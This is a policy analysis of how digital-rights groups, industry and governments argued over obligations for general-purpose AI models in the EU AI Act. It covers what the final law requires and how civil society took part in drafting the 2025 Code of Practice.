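- The duty to monitor systemic risks would begin only when models had become more powerful, which drew attention away from existing harms such as the unchecked use of personal data and the exploitation of data workers.

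On the third objection, AlgorithmWatch agreed almost exactly with Bitkom, which also rejected size as a measure of risk three days later. Bitkom concluded that the law should leave models to self-regulation, but AlgorithmWatch wanted developers and deployers to share responsibility, as in its September programme, and wanted criteria that reflect a model's effects on society. Such criteria would be difficult to apply, because before anyone has used a model, a regulator can find out how much computing power its developer used, but its effects on society are much harder to estimate. AlgorithmWatch did not propose a criterion, but it listed people who should help to find one, including social scientists and affected communities.

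AlgorithmWatch did not oppose voluntary codes in principle. The Spanish text provided for a forum in which developers of high-impact models would discuss good practice and write such codes. AlgorithmWatch wanted deployers, regulators, civil-society organisations, researchers and representatives of affected groups to take part also.

In Italy, the Hermes Center and its campaign Don't Spy EU wrote to members of the government and parliament and to Italy's representatives in Brussels. The Good Lobby, Privacy Network, StraLI, Period Think Tank and Gender & Policy Insights joined them. The groups wanted to persuade the Italian government to drop its support for the joint paper, according to Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, published on 24 November, the day of a technical meeting between the institutions. They questioned what Italy had to gain from a plan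 that suited French and German companies, and suggested that it protect its own open-source firms instead. This was a shrewd argument for the Italian government, but the groups did not say which duties they wanted for developers.

About two weeks before the final trilogue, Avaaz sent the negotiators a letter titled *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. Avaaz urged them to keep Parliament's requirement that companies as well as public bodies carry out fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk uses, and to resist any suggestion that voluntary codes were enough for general-purpose models. It called such codes "the death knell for effective enforcement of the AI Act". The letter's twelve signatories included Liberties, Corporate Europe Observatory, AI Forensics (a non-profit that investigates algorithms), a public-service trade union federation and the Future of Life Institute,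 which was running its own campaign on foundation models. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch did not sign.

Avaaz told the negotiators that nearly 240,000 Europeans supported the letter, and its petition page later put the number above 250,000. The signatures show that the subject could attract a large public, but they are weaker evidence of support for particular duties, because people signed one petition for both demands, under a heading about politicians choosing between citizens and corporate greed. Avaaz also polled small Spanish firms that developed or used AI, and reported that 89 percent supported the impact assessments. This answered the claim that small businesses opposed regulation, but it concerned the first demand and not the rules for models.

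The two demands, for assessments by deployers and oversight of developers, fit together less well than Avaaz suggested. Avaaz argued that general-purpose models made the assessments more necessary, because a deployer would have to think about harm in advance, consult the people affected and ask its supplier whether anyone had tested the system for those harms. But a deployer can learn from its supplier only what the supplier knows, and the supplier depends in turn on the developer. Avaaz's petition called for "enforceable regulatory oversight" of developers but did not name any test results or documents they would have to provide.

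Amnesty International published *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* on 27 November. In it, secretary general Agnès Callamard called the choice between innovation and regulation "a false dichotomy" that technology companies had promoted for years to avoid accountability. She asked the three governments to stop delaying the law. Her specific demands were for an end to the use and export of mass surveillance technologies such as facial recognition, and for public transparency about AI in policing, migration control and national security. Amnesty objected to the three governments mainly because they were endangering a law that it wanted for these other reasons.

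Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso of Open Future wrote on 28 November that "mandatory self-regulation" was an oxymoron. They wanted developers to be required to document all foundation models, including how they trained them, on what data, and with how much energy and other resources. Open Future accepted further duties for models that companies use at scale. It also supported Parliament's idea of exempting basic research and prototypes from the law, which it thought would protect innovation far better than giving up transparency for every model. It defended Spain's tiered approach largely because it resembled Open Future's own July proposal.

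The Mozilla Foundation tried to find terms that the governments could accept. Its paper *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* agreed with one side that developers needed rules, and with the other that rules could shut out the start-ups that challenged the largest companies. Mozilla proposed to keep the tiers but let some developers apply for a waiver from certain duties, such as a small company or research non-profit that releases an advanced language model as open source. The French company Mistral had released an open model that September, so the proposal addressed French concerns fairly directly. However, the AI Office would have had to decide case by case who deserved a waiver, and Mozilla gave no criteria beyond "well-justified cases".

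EDRi's main intervention in these weeks was its *Civil society statement*, published before the trilogue of 6 December. In it, 16 organisations asked the Council to regulate AI in policing, migration control and national security. The statement was not about foundation models.

### Objections from other quarters

Scientists, public authorities and authors opposed the joint paper too, for reasons that overlapped only in part with those of the digital-rights groups.

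Atomium, a European organisation for science media and democracy, addressed a letter dated 26 November to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. Pascale Davies reported for Euronews, in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, that the experts who signed it asked governments to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves, as companies might put profits before public safety and ethics. Two days later, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government alone. According to Bareis, they warned that if the law did not cover foundation models, the public would regard a weakened or failed AI Act as "a historic failure".

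Germany's federal and state data protection authorities took the same side in a joint statement. According to Table.Media's *German data protection authorities call for regulation of basic model*, they opposed taking foundation models out of the law in favour of self-regulation because the legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies. Legal certainty was also one of the governments' own aims, which their joint paper called "of utmost importance". The authorities had their own interest in documentation as well, because they would have to deal with many of the complaints about personal data in these models.

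In Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Wir fordern eine Bürger- und kulturfreundliche KI-Regulierung* (2023), 15 organisations of authors and translators from Germany, Austria and Switzerland complained that the German government had abandoned an earlier consensus on transparency and liability for developers. Their stake was different from that of the other groups, because they wanted developers to disclose their training data partly so that writers could assert their rights. Open Future also wanted this disclosure, but it works on open access to knowledge and had signed its July proposal with LAION, which compiles training datasets.

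Researchers, think tanks and civil-society organisations signed another letter that supported the Spanish proposal outright. The signatories included the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. In the passage published in the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, they called the tiers a balanced refinement of Parliament's position and wrote that Europe could be first to adopt binding rules of this breadth. AlgorithmWatch had judged the Spanish proposal to be a retreat.

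### Would the code have bound anyone?

The most common argument against the joint paper was that a code without sanctions is not binding. Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it, and described the plan as lofty principles with no external check. The claim that there was no external check is inaccurate, because the governments envisaged a body that might check the model cards and an authority that would publish suspected violations. Such publicity can hurt a company that sells to banks and ministries. Open Future called mandatory self-regulation an oxymoron, which is a little overstated, because a law can oblige a company to publish a document and leave the contents to the industry.

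Even so, the critics were right about the main weakness. The governments' own wording made the checks optional. A fine would have required repeated breaches, an observation period of unknown length, an analysis, an impact assessment and probably new legislation. The AI Act itself took more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal to the power to fine a model provider. A developer could therefore have withheld its bias studies for a long time with little risk of a fine.

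Another problem got less attention. The governments tied possible sanctions to transparency requirements, so a company could comply fully and leave a harmful model unchanged. If the Californian developer stated on its model card that the model ranks women lower for engineering jobs, it would have met its duty, and the Lyon firm would have learned of a defect it might be unable to repair. The enforceable documentation that Open Future wanted would have had the same limit. Only the proposals that required developers to reduce risks went further, such as Parliament's original text, AlgorithmWatch's September programme and, in part, the upper Spanish tier.

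Avaaz, Open Future, Mozilla and Bareis all pointed to the technology industry's record. Avaaz said that the EU's voluntary codes on disinformation and hate speech had failed, and that social-media platforms changed their services only once the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required them to assess and reduce harm. The comparison has some merit, because the EU tried voluntary codes first and then decided that it needed a law. But none of the four offered measurements. The law had applied to the largest platforms only since late August 2023, so Avaaz had about three months of experience to draw on when it credited the law with recent improvements.

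A model card also differs from content moderation, which required platforms to judge millions of posts, often against their commercial interest. A card is one document that outsiders can read and compare with competitors' cards, so a broken promise is easier to notice, though only where outsiders can test what the card contains. Open Future added that even wealthy companies avoid the cost of transparency unless a law compels them. Its evidence was thin for a claim about a whole industry. It cited a single passage from a paper, co-written by a former OpenAI board member, that counted private investment in more interpretable models and incentives to share information among "reducible costs".

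### Who would have paid?

Bareis wrote that the joint paper moved all the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. Mozilla made the argument more carefully, saying that start-ups that build on a foundation model would have to fix flaws they had inherited and would sometimes be unable to do so.

The best evidence for this came from the other side of the debate, in a position that the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, published on 30 November. The association agreed with the three governments that the law should concentrate on applications and that the Spanish tiers were impractical. But many of its members are small firms that use other companies' models. Without adequate documentation, it wrote, these firms would have to buy expensive compliance solutions, if they could comply at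 all, and would carry a liability they could not manage.

The association expected fewer firms to adopt the technology, so European developers would lose customers. It also expected the largest developers to gain, because they could afford to promise their customers protection against legal claims and smaller European rivals could not. On this reasoning, the plan might have damaged Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies it was meant to help. The association therefore wanted a clear list of minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of developers, including duties towards the firms that build on their models. BSA made a similar request when it asked for a formal exchange of information.

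"All the costs" was still an exaggeration. Model cards would have given downstream firms some of the information they needed, and a firm that used a model for low-risk tasks would have had few duties anyway. Nobody in the debate estimated how much of the cost would shift from developers to their customers, but industry and campaigners agreed that some would. A model card that developers could leave half-empty for years without penalty would not have solved the problem the association described.

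### From the joint paper to the final trilogue

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November, the day after the joint paper. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Every provider would have to document its model with a model card, as the three governments wanted, but models with systemic risk would also face additional monitoring, which the governments did not want. The Commission at first proposed to identify these models by computing power. It also proposed non-binding codes of practice to help companies comply, and did not mention sanctions. After talks on 21 November, the compromise became the new basis for negotiation.

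Parliament's negotiators had rejected self-regulation before most of the letters went out. One Parliament official called the joint paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (19 November 2023). Axel Voss, a conservative, wrote that even minimum standards would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which Parliament was already requesting. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, had been more flexible in public. On 15 November, as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, he said that removing foundation models from the text and leaving them to later implementing rules might end the deadlock, though he did not want that outcome. The groups' letters probably reinforced Parliament's position more than they created it.

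By the end of that week Parliament had a counter-offer. It would accept a code of conduct if all providers also had basic duties, such as giving other companies the technical information they needed to comply. Models with systemic risk would be subject to binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact, and the AI Office could examine their documentation. Negotiators met on Monday 27 November and made no progress on foundation models. The Spanish presidency, bound by the member states it represented, made clear it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

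Spain then revised its compromise, which the member states' ambassadors were to discuss on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. When the final trilogue opened on 6 December, Eunews still described the rules for general-purpose AI models as the main hurdle, ahead of high-risk classification and law enforcement.

According to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, the negotiators agreed provisional terms for general-purpose AI within a day, by early Thursday 7 December. The terms included binding duties for providers and a Commission list of models with systemic risk. Disagreement over law enforcement, the subject of EDRi's statement, delayed the final deal until late on Friday 8 December.

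## What did the final law give the groups, and how much did the issue matter to them?

The AI Act that Parliament approved in March 2024 puts binding duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, as the groups had been requesting since October 2022. But the duties to look for risks and reduce them apply only to the most powerful models, and the law leaves out some of AlgorithmWatch's demands. The wider coalition around EDRi judged the law mainly on other issues, especially what it lets police and migration authorities do.

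### Duties for nearly every model

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives the provider of a general-purpose model four main tasks:

1. Write technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand this to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
2. Give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
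3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rightholders have reserved their works from text and data mining.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the summary has to be public. Authorities must keep the technical documentation confidential, and the provider can invoke trade secrets to limit what it tells the firms that build on its model.

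In the recruitment example, the Lyon firm can now insist on being told the limits of the Californian company's model. A known tendency to rank women lower for engineering jobs is arguably such a limit, so the developer would have to disclose it, but Article 53 does not require the developer to correct it. The model card that France, Germany and Italy proposed had the same weakness, but under the final law the Commission can fine a developer that leaves the information out.

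Downstream firms that build on narrow models, which are trained for one task such as sorting CVs, gained nothing here. They still have to secure the information they need by contract, as Kutterer (2024) pointed out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December deal. Biased training data can spoil a narrow model too, and she called this gap a potentially missed opportunity.

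Providers of open models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights (the values it learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. They do not have to release the training data, although AlgorithmWatch had wanted that to be a condition in September 2023. The exemption is in one respect more generous than EleutherAI and its partners had proposed, because they had accepted technical documentation as a basic duty for every foundation model on the market. If the Lyon firm downloads a mid-sized open model, the developer owes it no documentation, so the firm has to find out the model's limits itself, though it can examine and alter the weights.

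### The heavier duties and the computing threshold

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under *Article 55* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include risks to fundamental rights. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. Parliament had wanted the developers of every foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts. The Act requires risk reduction only from providers of models with systemic risk, and does not require them to involve outside experts.

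A model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip performing a quadrillion of these every second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

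A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. AlgorithmWatch had argued in November 2023 that careful training on more data can make a large model safer, but here the extra data moves the model into the stricter tier.

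The negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, according to Kutterer. She expected any fixed number to lose its value as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power. The legislators allowed for this in several ways:

- The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. It now describes the threshold as under review.
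- It can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier. One of the criteria is reach, and the text Kutterer analysed presumed a high impact once a model was available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
- A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

AlgorithmWatch wanted a test based on a model's effects on society. The reach criterion comes closest to this, though the number of business customers only roughly indicates those effects.

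The Commission also uses computing power to define general-purpose models. According to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the guidelines cover models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. This is much narrower than Gebru and colleagues had wanted in April 2023, since it would normally exclude image recognition and simple statistical models.

### What a code of practice does

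Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which providers can use to show that they meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Under the self-regulation the three governments had proposed, the code would have been the main rule for developers. A European technical standard would eventually give providers more security than a code, because the law presumes that a provider that follows the standard complies with the duties it covers.

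Under the article, the AI Office may invite all providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil-society organisations, academics and downstream providers "may support the process". The AI Office and the Board, which represents the member states, must aim for codes that take due account of everyone concerned, including the people AI affects.

The law also let the Commission write common rules itself if nobody had finished a code by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The 2024 version at artificialintelligenceact.eu allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that option but kept the power to write common rules in *Article 56*. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the legal duties and publishes its findings.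 It is hard to tell how much the groups lost through the removal of general validity, because the law never explained what it would mean for a company that had not signed the code.

### Demands and results

AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal*, a press release on the agreement of 8 December 2023, welcomed the model rules with reservations. Matthias Spielkamp was glad that legislators had not left large general-purpose systems to self-regulation, and that developers would have to mitigate systemic risks and reveal their energy use. But he called the provisions "rather minimal". AlgorithmWatch had wanted much more, including protection for click workers (who label and sort data for AI companies), stronger rights for affected individuals, and accountability across the value chain. He also expected that large companies might find ways around the rules, and feared that after so much public attention,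 people might present the minimum as a compromise.

| Demand | What the Act provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on developers | Legal duties that the Commission can enforce with fines | Yes |
| Coverage of all models | Copyright policy and training summary for every general-purpose model; documentation for most; risk reduction only for models with systemic risk | Partly |
| Accountability along the value chain | Developers must inform the firms that build on their models, but most need not correct defects | Partly |
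| Data workers' rights | No duty in Articles 53 or 55 | No |
| Rights of affected people | Explanations and complaints concerning high-risk systems; no comparable rights against model developers | Partly, elsewhere in the law |
| Energy disclosure | Energy use is part of the confidential technical documentation | Partly |

"Rather minimal" fairly describes what the Act requires of most developers, because documentation alone does not make a model less biased. It fits less well for the most powerful models, whose developers must test for risks and act on them. Open Future had more reason to be satisfied, since in November it had asked for documentation of all foundation models and further duties for those in large-scale use. But the exemption for open models left a gap in that documentation.

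The groups' clearest gains for affected people were in the rules for high-risk systems. AlgorithmWatch credited civil society's advocacy for the requirement that certain deployers carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A job applicant, for example, will be able to ask an employer in Antwerp for an explanation and complain to an authority, but will have none of the rights against a Californian developer that AlgorithmWatch had wanted in September 2023.

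Even the new rights are weaker than they look. In *Packed with Loopholes*, an analysis for Liberties, ECNL and the European Civic Forum, Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) noted that authorities must take complaints into account but do not have to answer them. An organisation can complain on people's behalf only where consumer rights are involved, which helps with credit scoring but not with face recognition at a protest. Kutterer was more optimistic and expected the new transparency about models to help people who seek redress. That transparency can help them only indirectly, because the detailed documentation goes to authorities and downstream firms.

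The rule on energy use changed after the deal. The leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December 2023 would have given providers of models with systemic risk a separate duty to record and report energy consumption. The final Article 55 omits this duty, and energy consumption is instead part of the technical documentation. The requirement therefore also covers many less powerful models, but authorities see the figure only if they ask and must keep it confidential. Spielkamp was too hopeful in expecting that developers would have to reveal their energy use. The exemption for open models spares volunteer projects the energy measurements that EleutherAI and its partners had considered impossible for them. Article 53 also lets the Commission set a measurement method so that companies' figures are comparable.

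### How the issue ranked

EDRi's coalition sent the member states its letter on policing, migration and security on 29 November 2023, two days after talks on foundation models failed again. In the full text, Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), the signatories called for a full ban on remotely identifying people in public places by their faces or other bodily features. They opposed a blanket exemption for national security and wanted public information about high-risk systems that police and migration authorities use. AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International both signed the letter but did not use it to express their views on the model rules, although both had criticised the French, German and Italian paper in the previous ten days.

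On 8 December, during the final negotiating session, 70 organisations and 34 individual experts signed EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). They again wrote only about policing, migration and security, including predictive policing, AI "lie detectors" and the export of banned systems. One of the experts was Paul Keller of Open Future, who had publicly defended duties for developers ten days earlier. The letter probably left out the model rules because the negotiators had provisionally settled them the day before. That does not explain the same omission in the November letter, which the coalition sent while those rules were still open.

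EDRi kept the same priorities after the deal. In Cyprus Mail's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* (2023), the industry association DigitalEurope complained about the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models", while EDRi's Ella Jakubowska objected that the law took steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), quoted in Meyer's *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (2023), came closer to discussing models when it said the law would leave products such as virtual assistants "basically unregulated". This is too strong, because the developer of the underlying model has duties, although the assistant itself has few unless it serves a high-risk purpose.

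In April 2024 the coalition compared the law with its own demands in Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Staff of EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ECNL, ARTICLE 19 and other organisations contributed. The review discusses general-purpose models only in connection with energy. The coalition called documenting energy use a crucial first step, but wanted further measures on other environmental harm, such as the use of water and minerals.

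The review also has a section on lobbying by large technology companies, the heading the coalition had used in July 2023 for its one demand about models. In that section, the contributors criticised the rule that lets developers decide whether their own systems are high-risk, but they did not assess the obligations for models. In the same month as the review, Day and colleagues listed five flaws in the Act, none of them about general-purpose models. They did warn that the law left too much to the Commission, secondary legislation and voluntary codes, which could weaken its safeguards.

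The coalition's reasons for these priorities in July still applied, and it now also believed the law would give live facial recognition a legal basis it had lacked. The drawback of these priorities was that negotiators heard detailed demands about models from only a few organisations, such as AlgorithmWatch, Open Future and Mozilla, which disagreed with one another.

### Did Parliament trade surveillance safeguards for model rules?

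Parliament got binding rules for models and then gave way on much of what it wanted to ban in policing, so it may have traded one for the other. Negotiators certainly dealt with the two subjects together. Before the fourth trilogue, a note from the Council of the EU listed them as the topics that needed high-level political guidance, with possible compromises, or "landing zones", for both. The American privacy group EPIC also wrote in *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) that the last month of talks had stalled on two major issues, one of them the exceptions for law enforcement and national security.

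None of this shows that negotiators traded a concession on one subject for a concession on the other. The open letter of 8 December urged negotiators not to "trade away" rights, but its signatories blamed pressure from governments and security-industry lobbyists and did not mention models. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* likewise blames pressure from member states for the loss of a ban on emotion recognition in policing and migration. The governments had taken these positions before there was any deal on models. The coalition's letter of 29 November already objected to the national-security exemption and to the secrecy for police and migration authorities that later appeared in the law.

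The leaked text of 6 December also counts against a late exchange. It already contained both tiers, the threshold of 10^25 operations, the exemption for open models and the codes of practice. The final law differs from it in details such as the energy duty, so the Council did not win major changes to the model rules while the dispute over policing continued. If there was an exchange, the Council must have conceded on models first and gained concessions on policing afterwards.

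The deal on models also makes sense without an exchange of surveillance safeguards for model rules, because Parliament obtained binding duties while the three governments got codes of practice and lighter rules for smaller developers. Negotiators often settle a law as a package, and members of Parliament may well have accepted less on surveillance because they had won elsewhere. But the negotiators dealt with 21 open issues in 36 hours, and Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* noted just after the deal that the details of what they had traded remained unclear. A direct exchange is possible but unproven without minutes of the talks or a negotiator's account.

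## How did civil-society groups take part in writing the Code of Practice, and was the process fair?

Civil-society groups could comment on three drafts of the Code of Practice before the final version came out on 10 July 2025, and several digital-rights groups did so. Developers of general-purpose models could comment too, but they also met the drafters in separate workshops, and most reportedly received the full final draft when Parliament had not been consulted on it. The process was more open than a trilogue because everyone could read the drafts, but companies and campaigners did not have equal access.

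### From the first protest to the final text

The first dispute about civil society's role came before the drafting began. As ANSA (2024) reported on 11 July, members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission intended to involve only model providers at first. They feared that companies would then define the rules on their own terms, and wanted civil society and academics to take part too. A month earlier, the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders had gone further in *AI and the Right to Information* (2024), asking the AI Office to consult mainly independent researchers and public-interest groups.

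The AI Act did not require the AI Office to involve civil-society groups, but on 30 July the Office invited them to take part. The timing suggests that the MEPs' protest had some effect.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required civil-society organisations to be on the EU's lobbying register, have a presence in the EU, show a legitimate interest in the subject and represent a group that the code would affect. Academics and other experts could apply from anywhere and took part as individuals. Participation was unpaid, and all meetings of the full group took place online. Applicants had until 25 August, which gave them less than four weeks in the middle of the summer holidays. A parallel public consultation was open until 18 September and drew almost 430 responses.

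Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, the meeting of all participants, on 30 September 2024. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a figure of more than 1,400 stakeholders, possibly because it includes those who answered the consultation. Participants could join one or more of four working groups:

1. Transparency and copyright.
2. Identifying and assessing systemic risks.
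3. Technical measures to reduce those risks.
4. Risk management and governance inside the companies.

Thirteen independent experts led the groups as chairs and vice-chairs and wrote the drafts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office chose the experts from volunteers, who had to declare their interests and have no financial stake in the outcome. The experts had to combine the participants' comments into a text that reflected them "as far as possible". The rules did not provide for a vote, so a majority of participants could not force a change.

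The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and its announcements of the drafts show what each side could do.

| Stage | Any participant | Model providers in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, July to September 2024 | Answer the questions and send further material | Nothing extra |
| Before the first draft, autumn 2024 | Attend the opening plenary | Workshop with the chairs on 23 October |
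| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Attend working groups from 18 November; send written comments | Second round of workshops |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Attend working groups from 13 to 17 January; comment in writing by 15 January | Third round, from 20 January |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Attend working groups from 17 March; comment in writing by 30 March | Fourth round, from 24 March |
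| Final text, April to July 2025 | No further round of written comments | Reportedly, private meetings and sight of the text |

The schedule also caused difficulties. Participants had almost four weeks to comment on the second draft, but that period included Christmas and New Year. The working groups on company governance and on copyright met on 16 and 17 January, after the deadline for written comments, so their members could not draw on those meetings in their submissions. The AI Office had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February but published it about three weeks late.

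In the provider workshops, companies discussed the text directly with the chairs. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with everyone in the plenary (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024).

### What Liberties told the AI Office

Liberties, the network of civil-liberties organisations, answered the consultation with *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), which mainly asked for transparency. Liberties wanted models above a certain size or level of use to meet the Act's disclosure requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data governance, record-keeping and accuracy. It also wanted developers to name the sources of their training data, explain how they had used them, and tell people if the data included their personal information.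 Liberties pointed out that the EU's data protection authorities had already rejected an excuse developers often give for breaking the law, that they cannot identify personal data inside a model.

Other requests concerned how developers train their models. Many companies pay people to rate a model's answers and then use the ratings to improve it. Liberties saw this as a way to correct bias but wanted companies to explain what the raters did. It was more cautious about synthetic data, which is computer-generated data used in place of real records, because it can protect privacy but may also reproduce or amplify bias.

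On systemic risk, Liberties worried that a few companies would gain too much economic power and that their values would shape everyone's tools. It argued that a system with a large effect on the Estonian market alone should count as having a significant impact. It also wanted civil society to have a place in the working groups.

The AI Office granted the last request, at least formally. Several of the others could not be met through a code, which can explain how to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 but cannot extend the high-risk requirements to models or replace the Act's reference to impact on the Union market with one to a national market. The chairs could more easily use the proposal for machine-readable signals that let authors refuse the use of their work. The final code calls on companies to respect such signals, though the Act already supported this and many rightholders wanted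 it too.

### Which groups joined and which left

The best evidence of who took part is a letter from late March 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, about how the third draft treated fundamental rights. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, CDT Europe, ECNL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Avaaz, along with two frontier-safety organisations, Pour Demain and The Future Society. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) describes them as participants in its heading. They wrote in the full text, reproduced in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that each was "engaged in detailed argument across the Code".

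Some civil-society groups had been working on the Code for months. CDT Europe (2024) sent two documents commenting on the first draft and thanked the chairs for their efforts. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) belonged to three of the four working groups.

EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and Liberties did not sign the March letter, but they may still have taken part in the plenary. Liberties had at least answered the consultation, as had the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, in *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024). It is unclear whether the other three took part at all. ARTICLE 19 and ECNL are EDRi members, so they could raise the network's concerns even if its Brussels office did not attend.

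EDRi campaigned publicly for the Advisory Forum, a separate panel that the AI Act itself creates. In EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, 35 organisations and researchers asked for a timetable for it. EDRi called the Forum "the only formal mechanism" that gives civil society a voice in how the Act is put into practice. This was a fair point about the Code's plenary, which existed only because the AI Office had decided to hold one. Campaigning for the Forum also fits EDRi's earlier focus on police and border surveillance. Following the Code for nine months took staff that a small organisation might prefer to use elsewhere.

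Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the negotiations on 2 April 2025, citing the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. It was worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. Comments on the third draft had closed three days earlier, so it gave up little formal influence by leaving, and it gained publicity for its complaint. Eunews connected the withdrawal with a protest the week before by MEPs from Parliament's four majority groups.

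The groups that stayed also had doubts. One civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying involved let the Commission present the result as approved, but that the minimum standards might fall further if the groups left. Since the chairs could finish the code without them, staying was probably the better choice for any group with specific wording to defend.

### The investigation of April 2025

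Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, at the end of April. They interviewed people involved in the drafting, several of them anonymously, and analysed confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the code.

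According to their figures, the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, but just over 30 model providers were on the reported list of invitations to the separate workshops with the chairs. Of these, 15 were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. They included ordinary businesses as well as campaign groups, so a downstream provider such as the Lyon firm would also have been excluded.

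The working-group meetings offered much less contact. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool called Slido and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said there was no chat and that people could react to speakers only with emojis. Participants could apply to speak, but the deadline sometimes passed before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

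The groups had long wanted a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission had written in December 2024 that it would share the minutes of the provider workshops, but the investigation's unnamed sources said that other participants never received them.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels", according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This contradicts the Commission's own call for participants, which had announced that model providers would have workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

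Regnier could have defended the arrangement instead of denying it. Talking to model providers separately was reasonable, because they would have to carry out the measures and they know things about their models that outsiders do not, such as how long a safety test takes. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought one could see the arrangement as a compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. But these reasons do not explain why the groups had to wait until the last draft for a workshop, or why they did not receive the minutes.

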